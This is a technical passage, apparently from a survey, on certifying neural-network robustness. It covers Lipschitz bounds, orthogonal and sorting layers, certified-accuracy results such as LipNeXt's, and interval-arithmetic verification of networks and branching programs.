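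The bound for a loop that repeats the clamp also depends on how the code is written. In the branching form, every path has slope 0 or 1 and the program is continuous, so a hundred iterations still have a bound of 1. Fuzz also gives 1 if the programmer writes max(0, min(1, x)), but it gives 2^100 for the version with two ReLUs.

The bound for Dijkstra's algorithm grows only linearly with the number of updates, so repetition doesn't always lead to exponential growth. A dense network layer is more like Floyd–Warshall, whose bound grows exponentially, because every neuron combines many values that all depend on the same inputs.

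A feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, so the number of factors in the product is known in advance, but the number of times a loop runs can depend on its input. For example, "while x > 1 do x := x/2" takes more iterations for larger x. The verifier must therefore bound the number of iterations before it can apply the rule that raises the body's matrix to a power.

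## Training networks so that the bound stays close to the truth

The clamp's product bound depends on how one writes the network. The formula

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

also computes the clamp. For x = −2 it gives 1 − 1 = 0, for x = 0.4 it gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and for x = 3 it gives 1 − 0 = 1. Every weight is 1 or −1 and every matrix has norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is exact. Applying this version a hundred times still gives a bound of 1, whereas the version used so far gives 2^100.

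The person who trains a network can choose between the two, but a verifier that receives the finished network can't. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on this approach, divides the work into building a network with a known Lipschitz bound and training it to have large margins. A large margin alone gives little protection, because a small change to the input can eliminate it. Near one photograph, the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network fell from 10.2 to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same photograph.

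### Putting the bound into the training objective

Tsuzuku and colleagues had already trained networks to have large margins relative to their product bound. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, introduced a variant called GloRo, which adds an extra class for "not certified". The score of this class is the second-highest ordinary score plus √2 · L · ε, where L is the network's Lipschitz bound and ε is the radius to certify. The network is certifiably robust at an input exactly when its top ordinary score exceeds the extra class's score.

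If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and L = 4, the extra class scores 4.13 at ε = 0.2, so the first class still has the highest score and the certificate holds. At ε = 0.4 the extra class scores 5.26, which is the highest score, so the certificate fails. Training uses the ordinary classification objective on all the scores, including that of the extra class. No training image has the label "not certified", so training lowers the loss by widening the network's margins relative to L.

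The resulting global bound was fairly tight on MNIST but less so on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. Kuang and colleagues suggest that a penalty can tighten the bound because many settings of the weights, such as those that differ only in how neurons are scaled, compute nearly the same function, and training can move towards one with a smaller product bound. They prove that when a chain of square linear layers computes the identity, the product bound is 1 only if each matrix stretches all directions equally, but the proof doesn't cover networks with ReLUs.

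One could also train against a tighter bound. Abdeen and colleagues rewrite LipSDP's condition so that a solver can search over the weights and the multipliers together. Their training alternates between ordinary gradient steps and solving a semidefinite program, and the semidefinite program is the bottleneck for large networks.

### Layers that preserve length

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. Rotations and reflections are examples. An orthogonal matrix preserves the Euclidean length of every vector, because ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖², so its norm is 1. A network of orthogonal matrices and ReLUs therefore has product bound 1 at any depth. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

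An ordinary training step doesn't keep the weight matrices orthogonal. The simplest remedy, from the Parseval networks of 2017, is to add a penalty on the size of WᵀW − I to the training loss. This penalty keeps the matrices only close to orthogonal, so it doesn't guarantee a bound of 1.

A second approach computes W from unconstrained numbers with a formula that always returns an orthogonal matrix, such as the Cayley transform. This transform takes a skew-symmetric matrix A (one with Aᵀ = −A) and returns (I − A)(I + A)^(−1). When A is 2 × 2, it contains a single number a, which training can adjust freely, and the result is a rotation by the angle 2 · arctan a. Luo and colleagues note that the formula can't produce every orthogonal matrix. In the 2 × 2 case, it can get arbitrarily close to a half turn but never produce one. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*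 (2025) uses constrained layers of this kind in a network that labels every pixel of an image, and reports little extra training time.

The third approach changes the training step. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) multiplies each orthogonal matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix, so the product is also orthogonal. Since the steps are small, the first few terms of the exponential series are usually accurate enough. The errors from dropping the other terms add up, so after each pass through the data the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

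Image networks also need to combine neighbouring pixels, normally by convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position. LipNeXt instead moves some of the channels (the separate values stored at each pixel) by one position. This only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length. When the grid of weights is less than half as wide as the image, as it normally is, a convolution on one channel with edges that wrap around preserves length only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Hu and colleagues state this theorem without the size condition, which makes it false for very small images. For example, on a row of three pixels, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserve length.

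### Absolute values and sorting

A ReLU network can compute the clamp with an exact product bound, but no ReLU network can do this for the absolute value. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value with two weight matrices of norm √2, so its product bound is 2, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. Huster, Chiang and Chadha pointed out this example in 2018.

No other arrangement of ReLUs that computes |x| brings the bound down to 1. Suppose one did, and scale the layers so that every matrix has norm at most 1. The output changes by 1 as x goes from −1 to 0 and again as x goes from 0 to 1, so no layer can shrink the change over either interval. A ReLU preserves the full change in its input only if that input stays at or above 0. Every first-layer ReLU whose input changes must therefore stay on from −1 to 1, which makes the layer a linear map plus a constant on that interval.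 The same argument applies to each later layer in turn. The network's graph from −1 to 1 would then be a straight line, which contradicts the assumption that it computes |x|.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse removed this obstacle in 2019 by sorting the entries of each layer, either all together or in small groups, instead of applying ReLUs. For a pair, the operation is a branching program, "if a < b then swap a and b". Its branches agree when a = b, as in the continuity proof for Bubble Sort. On either side of that boundary it only rearranges entries, so it shortens no small change. With sorting, |x| takes three steps:

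- Map x to (x/√2, −x/√2), using a matrix of norm 1.
- Sort the pair to get (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
- Subtract the second entry from the first and divide by √2, using another matrix of norm 1.

A network that sorts its activations can compute |x| with a product bound of 1, which is the function's true Lipschitz constant. Anil and colleagues proved that sorting networks with bounded weight norms can approximate every function with the corresponding Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses the maximum norm and doesn't carry over directly to the Euclidean norm, which most certificates use.

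ReLUs can also work in residual blocks. The block x + 2 · ReLU(−x) equals |x|. The rule for sums gives it a bound of 1 + 2 = 3, but its slope is 1 − 2s, where s is the ReLU's slope. Since s lies between 0 and 1, the block's slope lies between −1 and 1. Several recent networks use larger blocks of this form, each with its own proof that the constant is at most 1. In 2025 Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed, bounded region.

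### Certified accuracy on photographs

The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least a stated distance. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. The table gives Hu and colleagues' figures for both on CIFAR-10. AOL (2022) has almost orthogonal layers, and BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025) has orthogonal ones. Distances are Euclidean, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the three radii are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

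| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
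| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Ordinary networks exceed 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so even the best network in the table loses some clean accuracy. AOL loses much more, but it has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius among networks trained without extra images. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the small dataset. The networks in the last two rows were also trained on artificial images from a generative model. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

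ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of photographs, is much harder. A LipNeXt with two billion parameters had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A second version, trained for radius 1, had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius. The earlier network it was compared with had 14.2% certified accuracy at radius 1, but it had only 51 million parameters.

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads by 3 percentage points at the smaller radius. The lead is half a point over BRONet trained with generated images, which certified 40.7% with 86 million parameters. Each model had an advantage in that comparison, BRONet's being the generated images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet.

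These radii are small. A change of length 108/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about two of the 255 brightness steps. A change of length 1, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, alters each value by about two thirds of a step.

None of these networks uses self-attention, whose standard form has no global Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues proved this and proposed a Lipschitz version that scores two tokens by the squared distance between them, but its bound worsens as the input gets longer. LipsFormer, a later design, replaces each part of a transformer with a Lipschitz counterpart. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and say that the Lipschitz versions serve mainly to keep training stable.

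### A product bound with sines and cosines

Kuang and colleagues argue that a suitable design can make the product bound better than more elaborate bounds. Their activation turns each number x into the pair (cos x, sin x). The pair moves around a circle at the same speed as x moves along the line, so no small change gets shorter or longer. The activation also makes biases unnecessary, since

w · sin(x + b) = (w · sin b) · cos x + (w · cos b) · sin x.

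The function sin x + sin(x + π) is always 0, but a bound that ignores biases has to allow a slope of 2. If the function is rewritten as a sin x + b cos x, both weights are 0 and so is the bound. During training, the product bound is multiplied by a number μ and added to the loss. Every 200 steps, μ is raised if the bound is above its target and lowered if it is below.

They tested the method on MNIST with layers of 100 neurons and ten target bounds from 10 to 100. It had the lowest training loss at the seven largest targets, but a residual design did better at the three smallest. At a target of 100, Sandwich, a design whose layers satisfy LipSDP's condition automatically, had 2.5 times the method's loss. An ordinary ReLU network trained with the same penalty also beat Sandwich at 100, so the penalty alone is quite effective when the target is loose. At a target of 10, the ReLU network's loss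 was six times that of the network with sines and cosines, which suggests that the activation matters more when the target is strict.

The evidence is still narrow. Every method at every target classified between 98.05% and 98.79% of the test digits correctly, and the comparison reports training loss instead of certified accuracy. It also omits sorting networks, which took too long to run. Kuang and colleagues included them in a second experiment, where a 1-Lipschitz network compressed and reconstructed digits. Their method's error was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the standard linear method, which the other designs at best roughly matched. Neither experiment shows how the method would do on photographs.

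### How much a small constant rules out

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness relates the Lipschitz constant to the number of parameters. Suppose there are n training examples with d inputs each, and the labels contain some random noise. Consider a family of functions with p parameters. With high probability, every function in the family whose training error is below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

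√(nd/p),

ignoring constant factors and logarithms. The theorem assumes that the parameters aren't astronomically large and that the function varies smoothly with them. It also assumes that the inputs come from a distribution, or a mixture of a few, on which every L-Lipschitz function stays within about L/√d of its average almost everywhere. The uniform distribution on a sphere of radius 1 has this property.

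The proof uses the fact that a fixed function with a small Lipschitz constant L has a probability of only roughly e^(−nd/L²) of matching the noisy labels of n examples with d inputs each. A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably, so for one of them to match the labels, p must be at least about nd/L². With 60,000 examples with 784 inputs each and 60,000 parameters, L would have to be at least about 28, and reducing it to 1 would take about 47 million parameters. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the true requirement is probably lower.

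The law also limits certified radii. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1, and a 1-Lipschitz score is at least m on every example labelled 1 and at most −m on the others. Dividing the score by m and clamping the result to the range from −1 to 1 gives a function that fits every label exactly and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/m. By the law, m can therefore be at most about √(p/(nd)), or 0.036 for the smaller network in the example.

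The way layers are built can also limit what a network can represent. In 2022 Bohang Zhang and colleagues proved that networks designed for the maximum norm lose expressive power, even with two inputs, if their activations act on each entry separately. Each row of weights in such a network has absolute values that add up to at most 1. Starting from (0, 0), raising either input to 1 changes a first-layer neuron's value before activation by its weight on that input, so the sizes of the two possible changes add up to at most 1. An activation with Lipschitz constant 1 can't increase either change, and the next layer's weights again have absolute values that total at most 1 for each neuron, so the same limit holds at any depth. But the larger of the two inputs, max(x, y), changes by 1 in both cases, so every such network misses it by at least 1/4 at one of the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

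Suppose the network has 100 inputs and must tell whether all of them are 0 or one is 1. By the same argument, it can't certify a radius above 1/200 at every one of these points, while the maximum function certifies 1/2. Sorting avoids this limit because it compares entries with each other. In the Euclidean norm, taking absolute values of separate entries is enough, because LipNeXt can rotate a pair (a, b) by 45 degrees, take one absolute value and rotate back to get the larger and the smaller entry. The rotation has norm 1 in the Euclidean norm but √2 in the maximum norm.

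A 1-Lipschitz classifier can still be accurate, as Béthune and colleagues pointed out in 2022. For any boundary between two classes, an input's score can be defined as its distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score is 1-Lipschitz and classifies every input correctly, and its certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary. For the step function, the score is x, and the classifier outputs 1 when x ≥ 0. At x = 5 the certified radius is 5, compared with 0.5 divided by a million for the steep network that approximates the step.

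The argument shows that such a score exists, but not that training will find it or that a network of reasonable size can represent it. It suggests that the loss of accuracy comes largely from requiring wide margins. The two ImageNet versions of LipNeXt fit this explanation. They have the same design and constant, but the one trained for the larger radius has clean accuracy 16 points lower.

### The certifier is also a program

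A bug in the program that computes a certificate can make the certificate wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in GloRo's public implementation and then wrote their own certifier. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes this certifier, which is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. According to Brau and colleagues, GloRo's code was made to certify 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58 in one demonstration, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

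One weakness of the tool is that it computes matrix norms by power iteration, which can underestimate them. Power iteration repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a starting vector, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. For example, the matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone has norm 2. Starting from (0.1, 1), the first estimate is 1.01, and after three rounds it is 1.98. If the tool stopped at the first estimate, its certified radius would be almost twice as large as it should be. Starting from exactly (0, 1), the estimate would stay at 1 however many rounds the tool ran.

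Gram iteration instead bounds a matrix's norm from above by the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. For the same matrix W, this gives 2.236. Applying the bound to WᵀW and taking the square root gives 2.031, and applying it to (WᵀW)² and taking the fourth root gives 2.001. In exact arithmetic, stopping early is safe because it makes the certified radius too small rather than too large.

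This computation is still needed with orthogonal layers, because rounding leaves the stored matrices only nearly orthogonal. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. If 64 matrices each had norm 1.001 instead of 1, the product of the norms would be 1.066, and a certifier that assumed 1 would overstate every radius by 6.6%. A sound certificate also has to allow for rounding when the network runs, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* does.

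## Why interval bounds shrink for networks and can fail to shrink for programs

Methods for bounding a network's local Lipschitz constant start by finding which numbers can enter each ReLU. The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which runs a computation on ranges instead of single numbers. The result is an interval bound, a lower and an upper limit that contain every output the input range can produce. Interval arithmetic works equally well on networks and programs. The interval bound for a ReLU network always shrinks as the input range shrinks, but the bound for a program with a branch may stay equally wide however small the input range becomes.

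### Carrying ranges through a computation

Adding the intervals [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d]. Subtracting the second from the first gives [a − d, b − c], because the smallest difference is the smallest first number minus the largest second one. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the ends. The ReLU never decreases, so applying it to each end gives the new interval. Every step returns an interval that contains all its possible results, so the final bound is sound. On a computer, it stays sound if the program rounds each lower end down and each upper end up.

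The width of an interval is its upper limit minus its lower limit, and the width of a box is that of its widest side. Ramon Moore, who founded interval analysis in the 1960s, showed that if each step widens a box by at most a fixed factor, the whole computation widens it by at most the product of those factors. In a network layer, suppose every entry of x has an interval of width at most w. Row i of the matrix W then produces an interval of width at most w · (|Wᵢ₁| + |Wᵢ₂| + …). The largest such row sum is the norm of W in the maximum norm. Adding b shifts the interval without widening it, and the ReLU cannot widen it either. For a network with L layers, therefore,

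output width ≤ ‖W_L‖ · … · ‖W₁‖ · input width.

The constant is the product bound in the maximum norm, so a small enough input box makes the interval bound as narrow as one likes.

In *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018) state this theorem for general activation functions. Their proof uses the lemma that a function with Lipschitz constant L has an interval bound at most L times as wide as the input. This is true of the exact range of outputs but not of step-by-step interval arithmetic. For example, the function x − x has Lipschitz constant 0, but interval arithmetic gives it a bound twice as wide as the input. The theorem is still correct in the maximum norm, because the argument above treats each layer separately.

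### The dependency problem

On inputs from 2 to 2 + w, the clamp ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) always outputs 1. Interval arithmetic gives [2, 2 + w] for the first ReLU and [1, 1 + w] for the second, so it gives [1 − w, 1 + w] for their difference. Reaching the upper limit would require x to be 2 + w in the first ReLU and 2 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it doesn't track that both ReLUs receive the same x. This is the dependency problem, and it makes the interval 2w wide, which is exactly the product bound of 1 · 2 times the input width.

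*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small network that computes an aircraft's steering angle from the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the intruder's angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, the other computes x + y, and the output is their difference. The intervals for the neurons are [11, 27] and [5, 11], so the output interval is [0, 22], which is too wide to prove that the angle stays at or below 20. But the output equals x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16.

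ReluVal, the tool from this paper, reduces the problem by using formulas instead of numbers where it can. Both neurons are always on in this example, so it subtracts x + y from 2x + 3y and gets the exact range. Using formulas cut the overestimate by about 86% on the tested networks. The formulas stop helping when a ReLU might be on or off. The true range of the clamp on [0.5, 1.5] is [0.5, 1], but the tool has to replace ReLU(x − 1) with the plain interval [0, 0.5], so its bound for the output is [0, 1.5], no better than without formulas.

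A function's interval bound, like its product bound, depends on how the function is written. On the square where x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the formula (x + y)² gives [0, 4], which is exact, while x² + 2xy + y² gives [−2, 4]. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) use this pair in an example in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*. They mainly study networks that control machines, where the dependency problem can grow at every step. Suppose a controller reads the machine's state x and returns −0.5x, which the machine adds to its state, so the state halves at each step. If the analysis treats the state and the controller's output as unrelated, [−1, 1] becomes [−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps the bound is ±57.7, while the true range is about ±0.001. Jafarpour and colleagues remark that such an analysis in effect treats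 the controller as an adversary. They instead bound the controller's output by linear functions of the state, which lets opposing terms cancel.

### Splitting the input until the bound is tight enough

A verifier can also tighten the bound by splitting the input range. If it splits [2, 2 + w] into k equal parts, the clamp's interval on each part has width 2w/k, and the union of these intervals is [1 − w/k, 1 + w/k]. In the steering example, splitting the angle of approach at 3 gives [2, 16] for one half and [6, 20] for the other, which proves the limit of 20.

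Wang and Pei's paper proves that this works for any network whose interval bounds are at most L times as wide as the input box. Cut the range of every input into N equal parts. The bound on each small box is then at most L · w/N wide, and it contains at least one true output. The combined bound can therefore extend past the true range by at most L · w/N at each end, so the total excess is at most

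2L · w/N.

Cutting the input ranges into finitely many parts is enough to reach any desired precision. But the formula printed in the paper combines only N boxes, matching the first part of each input's range with the first part of every other, the second with the second, and so on. With two inputs and N = 2, these boxes cover two diagonally opposite quarters of the square and miss the other two. Covering the whole region with d inputs takes N^d boxes, the same growth as in covering a region with tests.

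Precise bounds are enough to prove a property only if it holds with some slack. Cutting [2, 3] into k equal pieces gives an upper bound of 1 + 1/k on the clamp's output. A hundred pieces therefore prove that the output is at most 1.01, but no number of equal pieces proves that it is at most 1, although it always equals 1. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, face the same difficulty in proving statements about how likely a network's outputs are. When a number must be at least 0, they propose requiring it to be at least a tiny ε > 0 instead, much as Gao and colleagues use their tolerance δ. The procedure then fails to reach an answer only if the number is exactly ε.

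Cutting the whole input range into equally small pieces is wasteful. To prove that the clamp stays at or below 1.5 on [−4, 4], the left half needs no cuts, because both ReLUs output 0 there and the interval is [0, 0]. The piece [0, 1] needs none either, because its interval is already the exact range, [0, 1]. Only the inputs from 1 to 4 need pieces of width 0.5, so eight pieces are enough, compared with sixteen if the whole range is cut to that width. Xiang, Tran and Johnson use the specification to decide where to cut, and their method needed 3% to 7% of the computation of an earlier one that did not. In *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) use sample runs of the network instead and report a similar reduction on a robotic arm.

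ReluVal cuts the input whose estimated slope times width is largest. If the output only rises or only falls as some input grows, the tool checks the two ends of that input's range instead of cutting it. Cutting [0.5, 1.5] at 1 also settles whether each of the clamp's ReLUs is on in each half, so the formulas give exact bounds on both halves.

The tool's main test was a set of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, that advise uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. The tool was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, a verifier based on a constraint solver, and in four hours it proved a property that Reluplex had not settled in five days. This approach suits networks with five inputs, but for images with hundreds of pixels the cuts soon become too numerous. Many newer verifiers instead split on whether a hidden ReLU is on or off. According to Boetius and colleagues,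 the leading verifiers in recent competitions all use some form of branch and bound.

### Intervals and Lipschitz bounds

The tightest possible interval is at least as good as a Lipschitz bound. Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues prove this for the local Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm in *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks* (2022). On a box of width w, a continuous function reaches its smallest and largest values at points no more than w apart, so those values differ by at most the local constant times w.

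The theorem concerns the tightest interval, which is generally intractable to find, so it does not apply to the intervals that a verifier computes. For example, on [2, 2 + w], the computed interval for the clamp has width 2w, although the clamp's local Lipschitz constant there is 0.

Computed intervals can also be much tighter than a Lipschitz bound. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(kx + 1)), with k equal to a million, is a steep approximation of the step function. On inputs from −1 to 1, its Lipschitz constant allows the output to vary by two million. Interval arithmetic bounds the outer ReLU between 0 and 1, and therefore the output between 0 and 1, which is its exact range. A Lipschitz constant bounds a function's rate of change but does not account for a later layer limiting the total change.

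### Branches that keep the interval wide

On the interval [−w, w] with w > 0, the guard of the step "if x ≥ 0 then 1 else 0" is true for some inputs and false for others. The analysis therefore runs both branches and merges their results into the smallest interval that contains both, [0, 1]. This interval has width 1 however small w is, and no sound analysis could return a smaller one, because both outputs occur. Splitting the input range more finely confines the problem to a smaller piece around 0 but never removes it.

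It would be natural to blame the discontinuity of the step. But the following program always returns 0, so it is continuous:

if x ≥ 0 then a := 1 else a := 0; y := a − a

On any interval around 0, however narrow, interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for a and then [−1, 1] for y, so the excess never shrinks. The convergence proof for networks requires every step to map narrow intervals to narrow intervals. The conditional in this program does not, even though the program as a whole computes a constant. The continuity rules of Chaudhuri and colleagues fail on this program for a related reason, since the conditional by itself is discontinuous in a.

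A program can branch and still have intervals that shrink. Consider the clamp as a program, "if 0 ≥ x then 0 else if x ≥ 1 then 1 else x", on the inputs from 1 − w to 1 + w, with w below 1. The first guard is false, and the second may be true or false. The two reachable branches give 1 and [1 − w, 1 + w], so the merged interval is [1 − w, 1 + w], whose width 2w shrinks with w. An analysis that also uses the guard restricts x to at most 1 in the last branch and gets the exact interval, [1 − w, 1].

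The same argument works for other continuous conditionals. Suppose the guard compares a variable with a constant, the two branches give the same result at the guard boundary, and each branch widens a box by at most a factor L. If both outcomes are possible on a box of width w, the box contains a boundary point. The intervals from the two branches both contain the shared result at that point, so they overlap. Each has width at most L · w, so the merged interval has width at most 2L · w and still shrinks in proportion to w. Interval bounds therefore converge for a loop-free program built from such conditionals and Lipschitz assignments, just as they do for a network.

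Loops can cause the same problem without an if-statement. The loop "while x > 0 do x := x − 1" runs once for an input of 1 and twice for inputs just above 1. The merged interval for inputs from 1 to 1 + w is therefore [−1, 0] for every w between 0 and 1.

Networks can also contain something like a loop. In an implicit network, the hidden values z solve an equation such as z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b), and a computer finds them by repeated substitution. For a single neuron with z = ReLU(−0.5z + x) and x between 3 and 3.3, the true z lies between 2 and 2.2. Plain interval arithmetic, repeated until it settles, gives [1.8, 2.4]. Davydov and colleagues derive a pair of equations for the lower and upper limits that gives the exact range in this case. Under a condition on W, each round of their method brings the limits closer to a unique solution, so the final bound doesn't depend on how many rounds the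 computer runs. No guard decides when to leave the loop, so the output can't jump when one input needs an extra round.

### Splitting at the guard

A verifier can avoid the wide interval for the step by treating its two cases separately, with output 0 for inputs below 0 and output 1 for the rest. This proves that the output is never 0.5, which the merged interval [0, 1] does not rule out. The verifier has to split the inputs exactly at the guard boundary. If the guard is x ≥ 1/3 and the inputs run from 0 to 1, repeated halving never splits at exactly 1/3, so some piece always contains inputs from both cases.

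The boundary of a guard such as x ≥ y runs diagonally across the square of inputs. Cutting the square into k² small boxes leaves at least k of them on the boundary. The verifier can instead record the condition x ≥ y along with the ranges, but this requires a kind of arithmetic that takes more computation than interval arithmetic.

Keeping the cases apart also gives an exact bound for the program that computes y = a − a, provided the analysis handles the rest of the program separately for each branch. In one case a is 1 and in the other it is 0, so y is 0 in both. The drawback is that thirty conditionals in a row can produce 2^30 paths, more than a billion.

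Rounding makes this problem hard to avoid. A test is unstable if the exact and rounded values of a variable fall on different sides of the guard. Goubault and Putot, in *Robustness Analysis of Finite Precision Implementations*, bound the error that such a test can introduce. If the exact x satisfies x ≥ 1 and the computed x does not, and the two differ by at most u, then the exact x must be between 1 and 1 + u. The analysis has to compare the two branches only on this strip. For the clamp, the exact execution returns 1 and the rounded one returns a number between 1 − u and 1, so the error is at most u. For the step, an unstable test at the guard at 0 causes an error of 1, however accurate the arithmetic is.

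Goubault and Putot's analysis adds the result as a separate error term, labelled with the test that caused it. It can then merge the branches instead of following every path to the end, and an engineer can see which test caused a large error.

### Networks on which intervals are almost exact

Interval bounds converge to the true output range of any ReLU network as the input range is cut into smaller pieces, but a given network may need an enormous number of cuts. Some networks need none, such as the clamp 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). It uses x only once and each step is monotone, so its interval bound is exact on every input range.

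In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds match f's true range to within δ at both ends. This holds on every box in the region, large or small, without cutting the network into pieces.

The proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height at most δ/2. For each slice, it builds a network that is 1 where f is clearly above the slice and 0 where f is clearly below it. The sum of these networks, each multiplied by the height of its slice, approximates f. A final ReLU step keeps each slice's output between 0 and 1 even under interval arithmetic, so an imprecise slice widens the bounds on the sum by at most its own height. Only about four slices can be imprecise on any one box, two near the top of f's range there and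 two near the bottom.

The network for a slice consists of bumps on a fine grid, one for every rectangle of cells on which f is high enough. One bump per cell would not be enough, because if an input box overlaps two cells, each bump might be 0 somewhere in the box, and interval arithmetic would not capture the fact that at least one is always 1. A row of ten cells contains 55 runs of neighbouring cells, so a 10-by-10 grid contains 55², or 3,025, rectangles. With 784 inputs and ten cells per input, the number of rectangles has 1,365 digits.

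*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions. The proof requires only that the activation t can be used to build a function that rises from one finite level to another. For many activations, including the ReLU, t(1 − t(−x)) is such a function. With the ReLU, it is the clamp moved one unit to the left.

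They also showed that the size of the construction is due at least partly to the difficulty of the problem. Suppose an efficient method could turn any network into one with the same outputs, to within δ, and nearly exact intervals. One run of interval arithmetic on the new network would then give the approximate range of the original. For networks with outputs between 0 and 1, finding the range to within any δ below 1/2 is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem, and probably harder. Making a robust network provably robust is therefore hard in general, even though a provably robust version exists.

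### What no single network can do

The theorem allows a different network for each tolerance, and this is necessary. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement that interval arithmetic cannot prove.

An example with three points on a line shows why. The points −2 and 2 are labeled "positive", and 0 is labeled "negative". The function |x| − 1 has the right sign within distance α of each point for every α below 1. Suppose interval arithmetic could prove this for some ReLU network f, again for every α below 1. Since f is continuous, it must be 0 at both −1 and 1. The upper bound that interval arithmetic computes for f on [−1, 1] must then also be 0, and f reaches that bound at both ends.

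A sum reaches its upper limit only if every term is at its own limit, so we can trace the limits back through the layers. A first-layer neuron receives a straight-line function of x, so its output can reach the same limit at both −1 and 1 only if it is constant in between. A neuron in a later layer can reach the same limit at both points only if its inputs do too, or if its ReLU has raised a negative lower limit to 0. None of these limits changes when the box shrinks slightly. The upper limit for f is therefore still 0 on [−α, α] for α just below 1, and interval arithmetic fails to prove that f is negative there.

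Baader and colleagues' theorem still guarantees a network that works for any fixed α below 1, such as 0.999, so this limit rules out only a perfect network.

Networks with one hidden layer are much more restricted. For every α below 1, Mirman and colleagues construct a set of points, all at least 2 apart, for which interval arithmetic cannot prove that any such network classifies the whole set correctly within distance α. The number of points needed grows only in proportion to 1/α. Roughly speaking, if the labels alternate along a line, the function has to change direction repeatedly. Each change needs a neuron that stays active to one end of the line, and interval arithmetic adds the absolute values of all the active slopes, so opposite slopes don't cancel. A second hidden layer can clip such sums, as it does in the steep network above.

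### Training with intervals

Interval-based training searches for suitable weights directly. For each training image, it runs a box of altered images through the network and finds the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. The training objective uses these worst-case scores. If the correct class's score is still the highest, the network is certified on the whole box. This takes only about twice the work of running the network on one image, so it is practical at every training step. It also favors weights that avoid the dependency problem, such as those of the clamp that uses x only once.

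Training a network for tight interval bounds lowers its accuracy. Baader and colleagues cite a 2018 result for CIFAR-10 photographs in which each value could change by up to 8/255. The network's clean accuracy was 49.5%, and its certified accuracy was 32.0%. Later methods relaxed this training objective. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma and colleagues, 2024) combined the interval objective with an ordinary one based on attacks, and certified the trained networks by branch and bound. For the same box, clean accuracy was about 53% and certified accuracy was about 35%, roughly three percentage points above the 2018 result.

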